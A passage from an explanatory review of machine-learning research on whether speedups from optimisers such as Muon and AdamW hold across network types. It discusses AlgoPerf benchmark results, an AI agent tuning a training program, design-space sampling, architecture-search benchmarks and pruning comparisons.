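The difference between 1.1× and 1.4× is also tiny in terms of loss, a little over 1% with the scaling exponent of 0.05 that Qiu and colleagues cite. Still, that is roughly ten times the error Wen and colleagues found for AdamW, so Muon's settings would have to have been noticeably worse to explain that difference. Neither study helps much in predicting whether the gain would stay stable or vanish in a model hundreds of times larger.

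### A second benchmark with different winners

Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, also compared eleven optimisers, six of which were in the other benchmark. They trained 2,900 models of up to 720 million parameters, using about 30,000 GPU hours. For each model size and batch size (the amount of text the optimiser processes before each update), they tuned every method on a run of roughly the Chinchilla length, then mostly kept those settings for longer runs.

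The two benchmarks agree on a good deal. Weight decay matters for every optimiser, and the learning rate should fall to almost nothing by the end. MARS can beat AdamW, and Sophia is disappointing. But Semenov and colleagues' winners at 720 million parameters were AdEMAMix, which adds a second, slower running average to AdamW, and MARS. Muon came behind both, whereas Wen and colleagues found it clearly faster than MARS. (They didn't test AdEMAMix, so the benchmarks can't disagree about that one.)

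Wen and colleagues attribute much of this to batch size. Semenov and colleagues did their most thorough tuning with batches of about 16,000 and 131,000 tokens, while Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000. Small batches give noisy gradients, and AdEMAMix and MARS are both designed to average out noise. However, Semenov and colleagues found that MARS did badly with their smallest batches and improved with larger ones, which is the opposite of what this explanation predicts. They also used a batch of a million tokens at 720 million parameters, so small batches can't be the reason there. It seems more likely that, as Wen and colleagues also suggest, the larger models' learning rates of 0.001 to 0.002 were too low, since rates of 0.004 to 0.008 worked best in their own searches.

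The two benchmarks also gave conflicting results for longer training. SOAP's advantage over AdamW grew with more data in Wen and colleagues' benchmark, but in Semenov and colleagues' benchmark AdamW caught up with SOAP and eventually passed it. Wen and colleagues retuned the important settings for each amount of data, whereas Semenov and colleagues, at 720 million parameters, tuned on 16 billion tokens and reused the settings for a run of 48 billion. If SOAP's best settings change more with training length than AdamW's, reusing them could be enough to reverse the result, though nobody has tested that.

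Semenov and colleagues also tested the optimisers on a second architecture, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model contains several small networks and sends each token through only some of them, in this case two out of eight. They trained a 520-million-parameter version using the same settings as for their 124-million-parameter models, and the optimisers ranked almost the same as before.

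This result is encouraging because the test resembles the situation of someone who has a new architecture and no time to tune. But a mixture-of-experts model is still a Transformer with one component changed. Batch size made more difference than the new architecture. MARS fell well behind AdamW in the long mixture-of-experts run, which used batches of 131,000 tokens, but ranked second among the optimisers on ordinary models trained with batches of a million tokens.

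### Muon's origins in speed contests

Muon is a good optimiser to compare across kinds of network because people have tried it on so many. It comes from public contests to train a small network to a fixed score as fast as possible. The developers' results on PyPI's *Muon optimizer* page include two records. On the image dataset CIFAR-10, the time to reach 94% accuracy fell from 3.3 to 2.6 seconds on one A100 chip, a gain of about 1.3×. In the NanoGPT contest, which trains a small GPT-2-style language model, Muon improved the record by 1.35×.

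The NanoGPT record has since fallen from 45 minutes to about 2.2, but this 20-fold gain doesn't measure improvement in optimisers alone. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) points out that entrants may change the network and the optimiser together. Suppose a run takes 10 minutes at first, 9 with either a modified network or a new optimiser, and 6 with both. If the modified network came first, the optimiser cuts the record from 9 minutes to 6 and appears to give a 1.5× speedup. On the original network, it gives a speedup of only 10/9, or about 1.1×.

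Over many rounds, the entrants chose everything else to suit Muon, so putting AdamW back into the final record-holder would be an unfair test of AdamW. The runs are also very short, which favours Muon.

One advantage of contests over papers is that anyone can set a record by tuning the existing method. For example, a contributor reduced the number of steps Muon needed from 3,325 to 3,250 just by finding better settings. Because rivals look for such improvements, a weak baseline is unlikely to last long.

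### From small to large language models

Muon needed changes before it worked well on large models. According to *MuonAll* (2025), the Chinese developer Moonshot added weight decay and adjusted the size of the updates, then trained Moonlight, a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters, on 5.7 trillion tokens. Semenov and colleagues tested Muon with and without weight decay on ordinary Transformers of three sizes, and it did much better with weight decay at every size. The original, contest-winning Muon often did worse than AdamW.

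Large developers have adopted Muon quickly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists Kimi K2, GLM-4.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the models trained with it, and repeats the claim that Muon needs about half as many steps as AdamW. Wen and colleagues object to Moonshot's evidence for that claim because Moonshot used the same learning rate and weight decay for both optimisers and compared unfinished runs.

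The 2× figure recurs under similar conditions. *Muon* (2025), a paper on Transformers with mixture-of-experts layers, reports that the optimiser needs 48–52% of AdamW's FLOPs, but its settings were carried over directly from AdamW. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) reports a much smaller saving of 10–15% of the tokens, a gain of 1.1× to 1.2×, which stays constant or grows with larger batches. Together with the two careful comparisons, this suggests that Muon's real gain on language models of about a billion parameters is between 1.1× and 1.4×. Large developers have adopted Muon, which is some evidence that the gain holds at greater scale, but they may also have chosen it for its stability. Kimi K2, for instance, trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without any sudden jumps in its loss.

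### Muon outside language models

Results on diffusion models, which generate images and other data by gradually removing noise, are mostly positive for the alternatives to AdamW. Schaipp (2025), in *Optimization Benchmark for Diffusion Models on Dynamical Systems*, trained one on simulations of fluids, and both Muon and SOAP reached a final loss 18% lower than AdamW's. *Optimizers for Diffusion Models* (2026) compared seven optimisers on four types of diffusion model, using the same tuning procedure for all and three repeats of every winning configuration. Muon beat AdamW on at least one type, by six to seven points of perplexity in a test on text, but no optimiser was best on all four types, and the ranking changed from one type to the next.

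Muon's advantage per step also persists in much larger diffusion models. In *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026), Muon had a lower validation loss than AdamW after the same number of steps at four model sizes, from 1.3 to 15 billion parameters. But each Muon step took longer, and for much of the training AdamW reached the same loss in less time.

Some of the best evidence comes from tabular data, such as spreadsheets of customers or sales. In *Benchmarking Optimizers for MLPs in Tabular Deep Learning*, Gorishniy, Rubachev and colleagues (2026) tested 15 optimisers on 17 datasets. They gave each optimiser the same number of tuning attempts and ran its best configuration with ten random seeds. Most were about as good as AdamW on a multi-layer perceptron, which is a plain stack of layers. They then compared Muon with AdamW on five variants of that network, and Muon won 55 of the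 85 comparisons, tied 25 and lost 5. If the two were equally good, Muon would have won only about two by chance.

However, Muon raised the average score by only about 0.3%, and its tuning runs took 1.2 to 3 times as long as AdamW's. On the simplest network, averaging the weights over the course of AdamW training raised the score by twice as much as Muon did and took far less time. The 85 comparisons cover many datasets, but the five networks are closely related and represent only one broad kind of architecture.

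Muon can also perform worse than AdamW. *Beyond Adam* (2026) compared optimisers on networks that predict the forces between atoms. Muon beat AdamW on one of the two materials tested but was consistently worse on the other, liquid water. SOAP beat AdamW on both.

*Semigroup-JEPA* (2026) tested three different architectures on the same task of predicting a physical system. Compared with AdamW, Muon lowered the best validation objective by 15% for a GRU (a simpler relative of the LSTM), 22% for a state-space model (another recurrent design) and 17% for a Transformer. However, AdamW used a fixed learning rate of 0.00005 throughout, with no search for a better one. Part of the gain could therefore come from a poorly chosen learning rate, like the missing factor of two in the opening example, which weakens otherwise excellent evidence of transfer between architectures.

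Kasimbeg and colleagues measured how much Muon depends on tuning. They tried 100 configurations each of Muon and three other optimisers on the nine networks in AlgoPerf, a timed contest. In the contest itself, Muon came sixth of the 13 entries that had to use a single configuration. When the researchers picked the best configuration for each network, Muon's average speed score was 1.97, well ahead of NAdamW's 1.51. With one configuration for all nine networks, Muon scored 0.93 and NAdamW 0.99. Muon's advantage therefore transfers to a new kind of network mainly if people retune it for that network.

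### Karpathy's tuning agent

Tuning may soon take much less human effort. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in March 2026 Karpathy had an AI agent edit a 630-line program that trains a small language model. The agent ran about 700 experiments in two days and kept 20 changes that made training faster. When Karpathy applied all 20 to a larger model, it trained about 11% faster.

The retest is good evidence that at least some of the 20 changes work, because luck on the small model wouldn't make a different model faster. With so many attempts, though, some of the 20 could have seemed to help only by chance. Kahn gives no figure for the total speed-up on the small model, so we can't tell how much of the gain carried over to the other model.

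Both models share a design, and even the larger one was small. The experiment therefore shows that a set of improvements can carry over to a modestly larger model of the same design. It provides no evidence about convolutional networks or LSTMs, and very little about models thousands of times larger.

It also shows how much room for improvement a baseline can have. The agent changed both initial settings and training code, and improved even an expert's program by about 11%. If agents make thorough tuning routine, under-tuned baselines should become less common, and more of the published gains should hold for other networks.

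Karpathy expects the leading labs to go further, with swarms of agents that tune small models and promote the most promising ideas to larger and larger ones. This would work best if results on small models reliably predicted which ideas were worth promoting. In the Tencent audit, tests on small models identified changes that helped at 3 billion parameters, but did not predict which would help most. The labs would also have to retune at each size, or they might discard a good method because its settings no longer suited the larger model.

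## Timing one training method on many kinds of network

Most of the careful optimiser comparisons used language models of one design, so they can't show whether a gain holds on other architectures. Even a small change in architecture can reverse a ranking. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms*, Dahl, Schneider and colleagues (2023) trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with AdamW and with Nesterov momentum, an older optimiser. Nesterov momentum had the lower error rate, 3.8% against 4.1%. Then they changed the stride (how far each filter moves between one patch of the image and the next) in the network's last block. AdamW's error rate hardly changed, at 4.2%, but Nesterov momentum's rose to 7.3%. Warming up the learning rate brought it back to 3.8%, so the problem was the training settings, not the optimiser.

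Dahl and colleagues introduced the AlgoPerf benchmark in the same paper. It gives higher scores to training methods that work on many kinds of network without such repairs. AlgoPerf belongs to MLCommons, the industry group that runs MLPerf.

### What entrants may change

The first competition had eight workloads:

- predicting clicks on adverts, with a recommendation model
- reconstructing MRI scans, with a convolutional network called U-Net
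- labelling ImageNet photographs, with ResNet-50 and separately with a vision Transformer
- recognising speech, with DeepSpeech, which uses LSTMs, and separately with the Conformer, which combines convolution with attention
- predicting the properties of molecules, with a graph neural network
- translating German into English, with a Transformer

The organisers measure the wall-clock (real elapsed) time each entry takes to reach a target score on a fixed machine. They don't count training steps, because entrants can redefine what a step is.

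Entrants supply only the training method. They choose the update rule, the order of the data and the strength of any dropout the network already has. They can't alter the network, add new ways of distorting the training images or write faster code for the chip. The batch size is the only setting they may choose separately for each workload. They may treat convolutional layers differently from other layers, but they may not write code that identifies ResNet-50 from its layer sizes and looks up settings that suit it. These rules avoid the main problem with the NanoGPT contest, where entrants could change the network and the optimiser together.

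To set the targets, the organisers tuned four standard optimisers with 200 configurations each. They then reran the best configuration for each workload 20 times and took the median score. Even among these four, the best optimiser depended on the network. NAdamW set five of the eight targets, and older momentum methods set the other three, including ResNet-50's. But on the Conformer, the best momentum run got 13% of words wrong, compared with 7.8% for NAdamW.

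There are two tuning rules. Under *external tuning*, an entry tries five configurations on each workload and only the fastest counts. Under *self-tuning*, the organisers allow no outside tuning, so most entries use the same configuration on every workload. Self-tuning entries get more time, up to three times as much in the first competition.

To catch methods that fit only the published networks, Dahl and colleagues also designed 24 *held-out variants*, three for each workload. A variant might replace one activation function (the nonlinear function inside each layer) with another, or move the normalisation layers. The organisers draw the variants at random after entries close. An entry that fails on a variant, or takes more than four times as long as the fastest entry, gets no credit for the original workload. Dahl and colleagues found it surprisingly hard to design realistic variants that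 changed NAdamW's best settings, which suggests that good settings often still work on slightly modified versions of the same network.

### Why a steady method can beat a fast one

For each workload, let r be an entry's time divided by the fastest entry's time. The entry earns (4 − r)/3 points if r is below 4, and nothing otherwise. Its benchmark score is the average over all workloads. (Dahl and colleagues define the score as the area under a curve, which comes to the same thing.)

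Suppose method A takes 10 hours to reach the target on each of two workloads and never reaches it on the third, while method B takes 15 hours on each of the three. A is the fastest on the first two, so it scores 1, 1 and 0, an average of 0.67. B has r = 1.5 on the first two and is the fastest on the third, so it scores 0.83, 0.83 and 1. Its average of 0.89 is higher than A's, even though B takes 1.5 times as long on the two workloads where both reach the target.

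A method's score also depends on which other methods are entered. Suppose method C reaches the third target in 4 hours and fails to reach the other two. B's r on that workload rises to 3.75, its average falls to 0.58, and it drops behind A, although neither A nor B has changed. Efficiency gains therefore have to be calculated from the raw times rather than read from the benchmark scores.

### The first competition

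Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues (2025) report in *Accelerating Neural Network Training* that the first competition drew 18 entries from ten teams. Their tables list 15 of these, ten under external tuning and five under self-tuning. Five of the external-tuning entries beat the NAdamW baseline, but only one self-tuning entry did.

Distributed Shampoo, a version of the matrix-based optimiser Shampoo, won under external tuning. It took about 28% less time than the baseline on average, a speedup of roughly 1.4×. Schedule-Free AdamW came second, with 27% less time. It replaces the usual decay of the learning rate with a running average of the weights, so users don't have to set the length of the run in advance. These averages count a missed target as reached exactly at the time limit, which overstates the speed of entries that missed targets.

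The table divides the baseline's time by each entry's time, using the published results for the eight original workloads.

| Workload | Distributed Shampoo | Schedule-Free AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Advert clicks | 1.4× | 1.4× |
| MRI scans | 1.5× | 1.8× |
| Images, ResNet-50 | target missed | target missed |
| Images, vision Transformer | 2.1× | 1.6× |
| Speech, Conformer | 1.2× | 1.0× |
| Speech, DeepSpeech | 1.0× | 0.8× |
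| Molecules | 2.3× | 1.4× |
| Translation | 1.1× | 2.6× |

Distributed Shampoo and Schedule-Free AdamW have nearly the same average gain, but they get it from different networks. Testing them only on translation would suggest that Schedule-Free AdamW gives a very large gain and Shampoo a very small one. On the vision Transformer, Shampoo looks better. Shampoo was the fastest entry on only two of the eight workloads, and five different entries were fastest on at least one. The smallest gains in the table may not be real, because the baseline used a different software framework and the frameworks differed in speed by up to 12%.

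No entry reached every target. ResNet-50's target was the hardest, and only an entry called Generalized Adam reached it reliably. Distributed Shampoo reached it in at least one of its five repeats but not in most. Kasimbeg and colleagues suggest that the settings used to determine the target may have suited such a well-studied network unusually well. Another possible reason is that the target came from a momentum method, and Generalized Adam could switch to one. Someone who judged new training methods by ResNet-50 alone would have seen almost no progress, even though the same methods saved a third or more of the time on several other networks.

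Under self-tuning, Schedule-Free AdamW was the only entry to beat the baseline, taking 8% less time. It was also about 10% faster than the externally tuned baseline on the seven workloads that both could train, even though that baseline was allowed five configurations.

### What the held-out variants caught

The organisers drew six variants. Under external tuning, seven results on the original workloads lost their credit because of a variant. In one case, the entry crashed. In the other six, the entry reached the variant's target but took more than four times as long as the fastest entry.

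Five of those six cases involved the molecule network, on which an entry called CASPR Adaptive was exceptionally fast. One of the five was Schedule-Free AdamW, whose published score was 0.71 against Distributed Shampoo's 0.78. Calculated from the published times, its score without the variants would have been about 0.77. Schedule-Free AdamW would have won if the organisers had dropped the molecule workload altogether.

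Kasimbeg and colleagues describe the leading entries as surprisingly robust to the variants, but the test was fairly easy. On the advert workload, entries that reached both targets took only 5–13% as long on the variant as on the original. Each variant also kept the original dataset and most of the network. Passing therefore shows that a method tolerates small modifications, but it provides little evidence about how the method would perform on a new kind of network.

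The organisers found that the variants hardly changed the ranking but took a lot of computation and engineering. They recommended replacing all six with one or two new workloads, but acknowledged that the prospect of a hidden test may have discouraged entrants from over-fitting.

### Nine networks and one configuration

The second set of results, published in autumn 2026, covers 13 entries under the self-tuning rule. Kasimbeg and colleagues added a small GPT-style language model, moved the benchmark to newer chips and cut the time allowed for self-tuning to 1.5 times the normal limit. They describe scoring only on the nine original workloads and don't mention held-out variants, so they have apparently dropped the variants.

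Without them, entrants can choose their one configuration by trying candidates on the same nine workloads used for scoring. A high score then shows that one configuration can work well on nine known networks, but not whether it would work well on others.

The table shows six of the 13 entries. PyTorch and JAX are the two software frameworks that entrants could use.

| Rank | Entry | Framework | Score | Targets reached |
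|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Schedule-Free AdamW, new version | PyTorch | 0.57 | 6 of 9 |
| 2 | AdEMAMix, in effect AdamW | PyTorch | 0.52 | 6 of 9 |
| 5 | Schedule-Free AdamW, new version | JAX | 0.44 | 5 of 9 |
| 6 | Muon | PyTorch | 0.42 | 4 of 9 |
| 10 | Muon | JAX | 0.28 | 3 of 9 |
| 12 | AdEMAMix | PyTorch | 0.25 | 3 of 9 |

The second-placed entry used AdEMAMix but, by accident, effectively ran AdamW. It phased in AdEMAMix's slow running average over 500,000 steps, and the workloads last only about 8,000 to 113,000 steps, so the average never had much effect. The entry was therefore a carefully tuned old optimiser, and it beat nearly all the new ones.

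The other AdEMAMix entry did use the slow average. It reached the language model's target 1.4 times faster than the accidental AdamW, which fits AdEMAMix's success in Semenov and colleagues' language-model benchmark. But it reached only two other targets, so at least with a single configuration, the gain on language didn't carry over to most of the other networks.

Muon's results were similarly uneven. Compared with the accidental AdamW in the same framework, it was 1.1 times faster on adverts, 1.2 times faster on language and translation, and 3.4 times faster on molecules. The gain on language is within the 1.1 to 1.4 times found in the careful studies of language models. But Muon missed the targets for MRI scans and the Conformer, while AdamW reached both.

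Schedule-Free AdamW originally mishandled batch normalisation, which stores running averages of a network's internal values for use at test time. It collected these averages at one set of weights and then tested the network at another, which badly disrupted training on ResNet-50. The new version corrects this and trains stably, but still misses the target. A researcher working only on networks without batch normalisation would not have noticed the fault.

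### Moving the targets

None of the 13 entries reached the ResNet-50 target, and an entry that narrowly misses a target scores the same as one that fails completely. Kasimbeg and colleagues therefore recalculated the ranking with easier targets. Easing every target by 12% moved Muon from sixth place to first. Easing them by 10% moved the genuine AdEMAMix from twelfth to second and the accidental AdamW from second to seventh.

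So the ranking depends heavily on how good a result the user needs. But easing the targets by 12% lowers the required accuracy for ResNet-50 from about 77% to 68%, which few users would accept. The time saved by easing targets also varies widely between workloads. With targets eased by 10%, the NAdamW baseline needed only about 5% of its original time on adverts but 75% on the language model. Muon and AdEMAMix probably make fast early progress on many networks but, with one shared configuration, often fail to reach the full targets.

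### When the software decides

Wall-clock time depends partly on the quality of the code, and in 2026 this may have affected the results as much as the optimisers did. The new Schedule-Free AdamW ran in both PyTorch and JAX with the same main settings. The PyTorch version reached six targets and the JAX version reached five, but only three of these targets were the same.

The other entries show the same pattern. Even with targets eased by 10%, none of the six PyTorch entries reached the target on ResNet-50 or the vision Transformer, while six of the seven JAX entries reached it on each. The results were reversed on the two speech networks, where five of the six PyTorch entries reached each target and no JAX entry reached either. For these four networks, an entry's framework predicted success far better than its optimiser did.

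Differences in speed explain at least part of this. For Schedule-Free AdamW, a step on DeepSpeech took more than five times as long in JAX as in PyTorch, partly because the organisers had switched off JAX's faster LSTM code after finding a bug in it. On ResNet-50, a step took about 2.4 times as long in PyTorch, for reasons the organisers are still investigating. Speed may not explain everything, since several PyTorch runs on the vision Transformer levelled off at about 65% accuracy, far below the target. The organisers had reduced the speed gaps to about 12% for the first competition, so its results are more trustworthy in this respect.

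Both software and settings affected Muon's score. The JAX entry scored 0.28 and the PyTorch entry scored 0.42. The JAX entry repeated Muon's extra matrix calculations on every chip, while the PyTorch entry divided them among the chips. Kasimbeg and colleagues changed one thing at a time to explain the difference. Switching to PyTorch added 0.01 and dividing the calculations added 0.02. Using the PyTorch entry's settings added 0.11, most of the difference.

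### The cost of one setting everywhere

Dahl and colleagues had already measured how much sharing one setting across workloads can worsen results. They tried 100 settings for each of four training algorithms on the eight workloads. Every setting had a final score at least 16.9% worse on at least one workload than the best setting for that workload.

Kasimbeg and colleagues measured how much training slows when every workload uses the same setting, in the same 100-setting experiment that showed how much Muon depends on tuning. They defined a setting's speed on a workload as the time limit divided by the time needed to reach the target. Runs that would need more than twice the limit got a speed of zero. *Retention* is the average speed of the best single setting divided by the average speed when each workload gets its own best setting. The last column below converts this into the factor by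 which separate tuning raises the average speed.

| Optimiser | Retention | Gain from tuning each network separately |
|---|---|---|
| NAdamW | 65.5% | 1.5× |
| DiLoCo | 61.4% | 1.6× |
| Muon | 47.0% | 2.1× |
| AdEMAMix | 41.5% | 2.4× |

(DiLoCo runs AdamW for 50 to 150 steps at a time and then takes a larger step in the direction the weights have moved.)

All four factors are larger than the lead of about 1.3× that Muon had over NAdamW with separate tuning. So choosing the right settings for each network helped more than choosing the better optimiser.

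The differences between optimisers are less certain, because the ranges of settings were not equally wide. DiLoCo's main learning rate varied by a factor of about three, while one of Muon's learning-rate settings varied by a factor of a million. A hundred random draws from a very wide range are less likely to include a setting that suits all nine networks, so Muon's low retention may be partly due to its wide search range. Some of the times are also projections, because those runs ended before reaching the target.

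Optimisers advertised as needing no learning rate don't solve the problem yet. Kasimbeg, Roulet and colleagues (2025), in *How far away are truly hyperparameter-free learning algorithms?*, tested several of them on the eight workloads with their published default settings. Only one method reached any target, and it reached just one. After a search for better defaults across all eight workloads, the two most promising methods, Prodigy and Mechanic, reached four or five targets each. They were then competitive with AdamW and NAdamW after a similar search, but not clearly better. The search and the test used the same workloads, so these defaults might do worse on a new network.

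### A test on networks left out

A better test of transfer is to choose settings on some networks and try them on another. Medapati, Kasimbeg and colleagues (2025) did this for NAdamW in *Training neural networks faster with minimal tuning using pre-computed lists of hyperparameters*, running 200 settings on each of the eight workloads. At most 24 settings reached the target on any workload, and only two did on ResNet-50.

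They then left out one workload at a time and used the other seven to build a list of five settings. They started with the setting that did best across the seven, then repeatedly added the one that most improved the list as a whole. They tried all five settings on the workload they had left out.

By their count, the lists succeeded on seven of the eight unseen workloads. That count may be slightly too high, because the best score they report for the Conformer, 7.97% of words wrong, misses their target of 7.85%. Trying five learning rates succeeded on only two workloads. An earlier list that other researchers had built from small-scale problems succeeded on none. Medapati and colleagues think this is probably because those problems were so much smaller.

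This is the best evidence from AlgoPerf that settings can transfer to a different kind of network. It supports a weaker claim than the competition's self-tuning rule requires, since the user still has to train five times and keep the best result. ResNet-50 and the vision Transformer also share a dataset, as do the two speech networks, so some of the unseen networks had a closely related one among the other seven. The one failure was translation, the only workload that involved written language. Medapati and colleagues expect a larger and more varied set of workloads to help in such cases.

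### What AlgoPerf leaves out

Eight or nine workloads is still a small number, though most optimiser papers use far fewer. Removing a single workload from the first competition changed the winner under external tuning in only one case, but ranking the entries on just three workloads changed the order substantially. The benchmark also weights every workload equally, so advert prediction counts as much as language modelling.

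The networks are also small by current standards. In 2026 the longest time limit was about 27 hours on four A100 chips, while developers train their largest models on thousands of chips for weeks or months. Dahl and colleagues acknowledge that how training methods compare might depend on batch size, and that a single type of machine covers only a narrow range of them.

They also point to a bias that more workloads of the same kind wouldn't remove. Popular optimisers and popular networks developed together, so it isn't surprising that Adam works well on networks people designed while using Adam. A new optimiser might make it practical to train a kind of network that nobody uses today because existing methods can't train it, but its AlgoPerf score wouldn't reflect that.

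## Measuring gains over large collections of architectures

AlgoPerf's nine workloads are enough to show that gains vary between networks, but they give little basis for predicting how a method will do on a tenth. Suppose a technique speeds up five networks by 1.1×, 1.3×, 1.5×, 2.0× and 3.0×. It helped every time, and the geometric mean speedup is 1.67×, but its effect on a sixth network would still be hard to predict.

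There is a standard answer if the five networks are a random sample and gains are log-normal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. The five logarithms have a mean m of 0.511 and a standard deviation s of 0.395. The 95% prediction interval for the next network is

exp(m ± t · s · √(1 + 1/n))

where n is 5 and t, the multiplier for such a small sample, is 2.78. The interval runs from about 0.5× to 5.5×. The sixth network could plausibly run at half its old speed, and there is about a 15% chance that it will slow down at all.

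The average gain is less uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.02× to 2.7×. With 100 networks and the same spread, that interval would narrow to between 1.5× and 1.8×. But the prediction interval for one more network would still run from 0.76× to 3.7×, because a larger sample doesn't make the networks more alike. Someone estimating the gain on a single new architecture therefore needs to know the spread as well as the average.

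The networks in famous benchmarks are not a random sample, partly because researchers develop their techniques on them. The real uncertainty is therefore greater than the formula gives, and the difference can't be estimated from the five results. One remedy is to define a population of networks and sample from it.

### Sampling whole families of networks

Radosavovic, Johnson and colleagues (2019) measured gains over large collections of image classifiers in *On Network Design Spaces for Visual Recognition*. They define a *design space* as a family of networks plus a list of allowed values for each structural choice. Each network in their ResNet space has three stages, and each stage can have any of 9 depths and 12 widths, which gives (9 × 12)³, or about 1.26 million, networks. They trained 25,000 networks from each of four design spaces on CIFAR-10.

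They first showed that comparing only the best networks can be misleading. They drew 100 networks from the ResNet space as the baseline and 1,000 from the same space as the "new method". The best of the 1,000 beat the best of the 100 in 90% of trials. We would expect this, because each of the 1,100 networks is equally likely to be the best, so the best one is in the larger group 1,000/1,100, or about 91%, of the time. A team that tries ten times as many versions of its own design as of the baseline will therefore usually appear to have made progress, even if its design is no better.

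Radosavovic and colleagues compare whole distributions instead. For each error rate e, they plot F(e), the share of networks with an error below e, and measure the largest vertical gap between two such curves. The gap between the curves for the 100 and the 1,000 networks was only 0.079, well within what chance would produce (p = 0.60). They also weight the networks so that both groups have the same mix of sizes, because a space with more large networks would otherwise look better designed than it is.

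The method can measure how a technique affects a population of networks. One of the four spaces, Vanilla, is the ResNet space without shortcuts. More than 80% of the ResNets had an error below 8%, compared with about 15% of the Vanilla networks. Researchers who drew ten networks from each space and compared only the best would find a Vanilla network below 8% about four times in five, and might conclude that shortcuts matter little. The distributions show that shortcuts make good results much more common.

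Measuring gains over many architectures need not take much computation. Between 100 and 1,000 networks are enough for a useful comparison. Training 500 small networks took about 250 GPU-hours, compared with 192 for a single ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

### Design rules that held in new settings

A follow-up paper, *Designing Network Design Spaces* (Radosavovic, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2020), used the same approach to look for general design rules. The starting space had 16 adjustable numbers and about 10¹⁸ possible networks. At each step the researchers added a restriction, trained 500 small networks for ten epochs each, and checked whether the error distribution had got worse. Making all stages share certain settings did not worsen it, and making the layers wider towards the end of the network improved it considerably. The final space, RegNet, has six adjustable numbers and about 3 × 10⁸ networks.

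RegNet also outperformed the earlier design spaces in every test with larger networks, longer training, an extra stage or different building blocks, and the ranking of the spaces never changed. This is good evidence that rules found on a population of small, briefly trained networks can transfer to other settings, at least among convolutional networks.

Some popular techniques did badly in this population. Depthwise convolution, in which each filter processes a single input channel, is common in mobile networks but made the RegNet distribution worse. The EfficientNet paper had found that larger input images help larger networks, but RegNets did best with a fixed image size.

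The researchers also retrained EfficientNets with RegNet's simple recipe, retuning only the learning rate and weight decay. The table compares networks with similar FLOPs per image by how often their top guess on ImageNet is wrong.

| EfficientNet version | Published error | Error with the shared recipe | Comparable RegNet, shared recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| B0 | 23.7% | 24.9% | 25.9% |
| B3 | 18.9% | 22.5% | 22.0% |
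| B5 | 16.7% | 21.5% | 20.1% |

Under the shared training recipe, EfficientNet-B0, the source of Hernandez and Brown's 44× figure, kept a one-point lead over the comparable RegNet, but the larger EfficientNets lost their lead. Much of their published advantage therefore came from the original training recipe. The shared recipe may have put them at a disadvantage, since it was short and left out most of the regularisation that their designers had used. Still, B5 took 135 hours to train, compared with 28 for its RegNet counterpart, although it needed only about a quarter more FLOPs per image.

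Sampling thousands of networks from one family reduces the uncertainty about that family but not about others. A sample of 25,000 ResNets, for example, doesn't show whether a gain holds for Transformers. Even within a family, the sample depends on the range of depths and widths the researchers chose, and random sampling doesn't produce networks in the proportions that people use them.

### Popular benchmarks for architecture search

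Automated architecture search combines a space of possible networks with an algorithm that searches it for good ones. In 2019, Radosavovic and colleagues sampled networks from the spaces used by five well-known search methods and found that the spaces differed greatly in quality. Some of the gains that papers had credited to a better search algorithm may therefore have come from a better space. Differences in training recipes also affected comparisons. The published error on CIFAR-10 was 6.61% for the hand-designed ResNet-110 and 2.83% for a network found by the search method DARTS. When Radosavovic and colleagues trained both with the DARTS recipe, the errors were 3.65% and 2.63%, so the gap fell from 3.8 points to 1.0. The DARTS network also used about twice as many FLOPs as ResNet-110.

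Tabular benchmarks remove both problems. Their creators train every network in a space with one recipe and store the results, so a search algorithm can look up a score instead of training a network. NAS-Bench-101, with 423,624 networks, and NAS-Bench-201, with 6,466, became especially popular. Both cover only image classification.

*NAS-Bench-Suite* (Mehta, White and colleagues, 2022) tested whether conclusions from these two hold elsewhere, using 25 combinations of search space and dataset, including some for speech and language. It compared five search algorithms and, separately, five predictors, which estimate before a network is trained how good it will be. The table gives the average rank of some of these algorithms and predictors with default settings, where 1 is best and 5 is worst.

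| Method | Type | NAS-Bench-101 and 201 | All other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local search | Search algorithm | 1.50 | 3.13 |
| Regularised evolution | Search algorithm | 3.00 | 2.11 |
| Random search | Search algorithm | 4.50 | 3.06 |
| NAO | Predictor | 1.17 | 4.08 |
| Random forest | Predictor | 2.17 | 1.33 |

Local search was the best algorithm on the popular benchmarks, but on the other benchmarks it did slightly worse than picking networks at random. NAO fell from first place to joint last. The random forest did well on both sets.

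Ranks exaggerate some of these reversals, because in some spaces nearly all the networks are about equally good, so a tiny difference in accuracy can change the order. But researchers used the rankings to choose between methods, and here the popular benchmarks would have led them to the wrong choice.

Tuning didn't transfer reliably either. Settings tuned on one benchmark often made a method worse on another, and for search algorithms this sometimes happened even between tasks that shared a search space. The AlgoPerf lists of five settings did better on unseen networks, but their users could try all five and keep the best. *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey, warns that a field can over-fit to a few benchmarks if it relies on them too heavily.

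### Pruning, with many networks but few in common

Research on pruning had almost the opposite problem, because it covered many architectures but its results were hard to compare. Pruning removes weights from a trained network so that it needs less memory and computation to run. *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?* (Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues, 2020) collected results from 81 papers and found 49 datasets and 132 architectures, in 195 combinations. The most common combination, the network VGG-16 on the ImageNet dataset, appeared in only 22 papers. More than a quarter of the papers compared their method with no other pruning method, and another quarter compared it with just one.

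As a result, Blalock and colleagues could not work out which methods were best or how much the field had progressed. If one paper reports a 3× saving on VGG-16 and another reports 2× on ResNet-50, the difference could come from the method or the network. Researchers can use a large collection of networks to separate the two only if they run several methods on the same networks.

Papers did not even count FLOPs the same way. Three papers gave 371 million, 724 million and 1.5 billion FLOPs for running AlexNet on one image. The same pruned AlexNet could therefore appear to give anything from a 1× to a 4× saving, depending on which count was used for the original network.

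Blalock and colleagues then pruned more than 800 networks under controlled conditions. They compared a method that removes the smallest weights in each layer with one that also uses gradients and chooses weights from anywhere in the network. The gradient method was consistently better on a VGG network and consistently worse on ResNet-56, although both networks classified the same CIFAR-10 images. Researchers who tested only one of these networks would therefore have recommended the method that did worse on the other.

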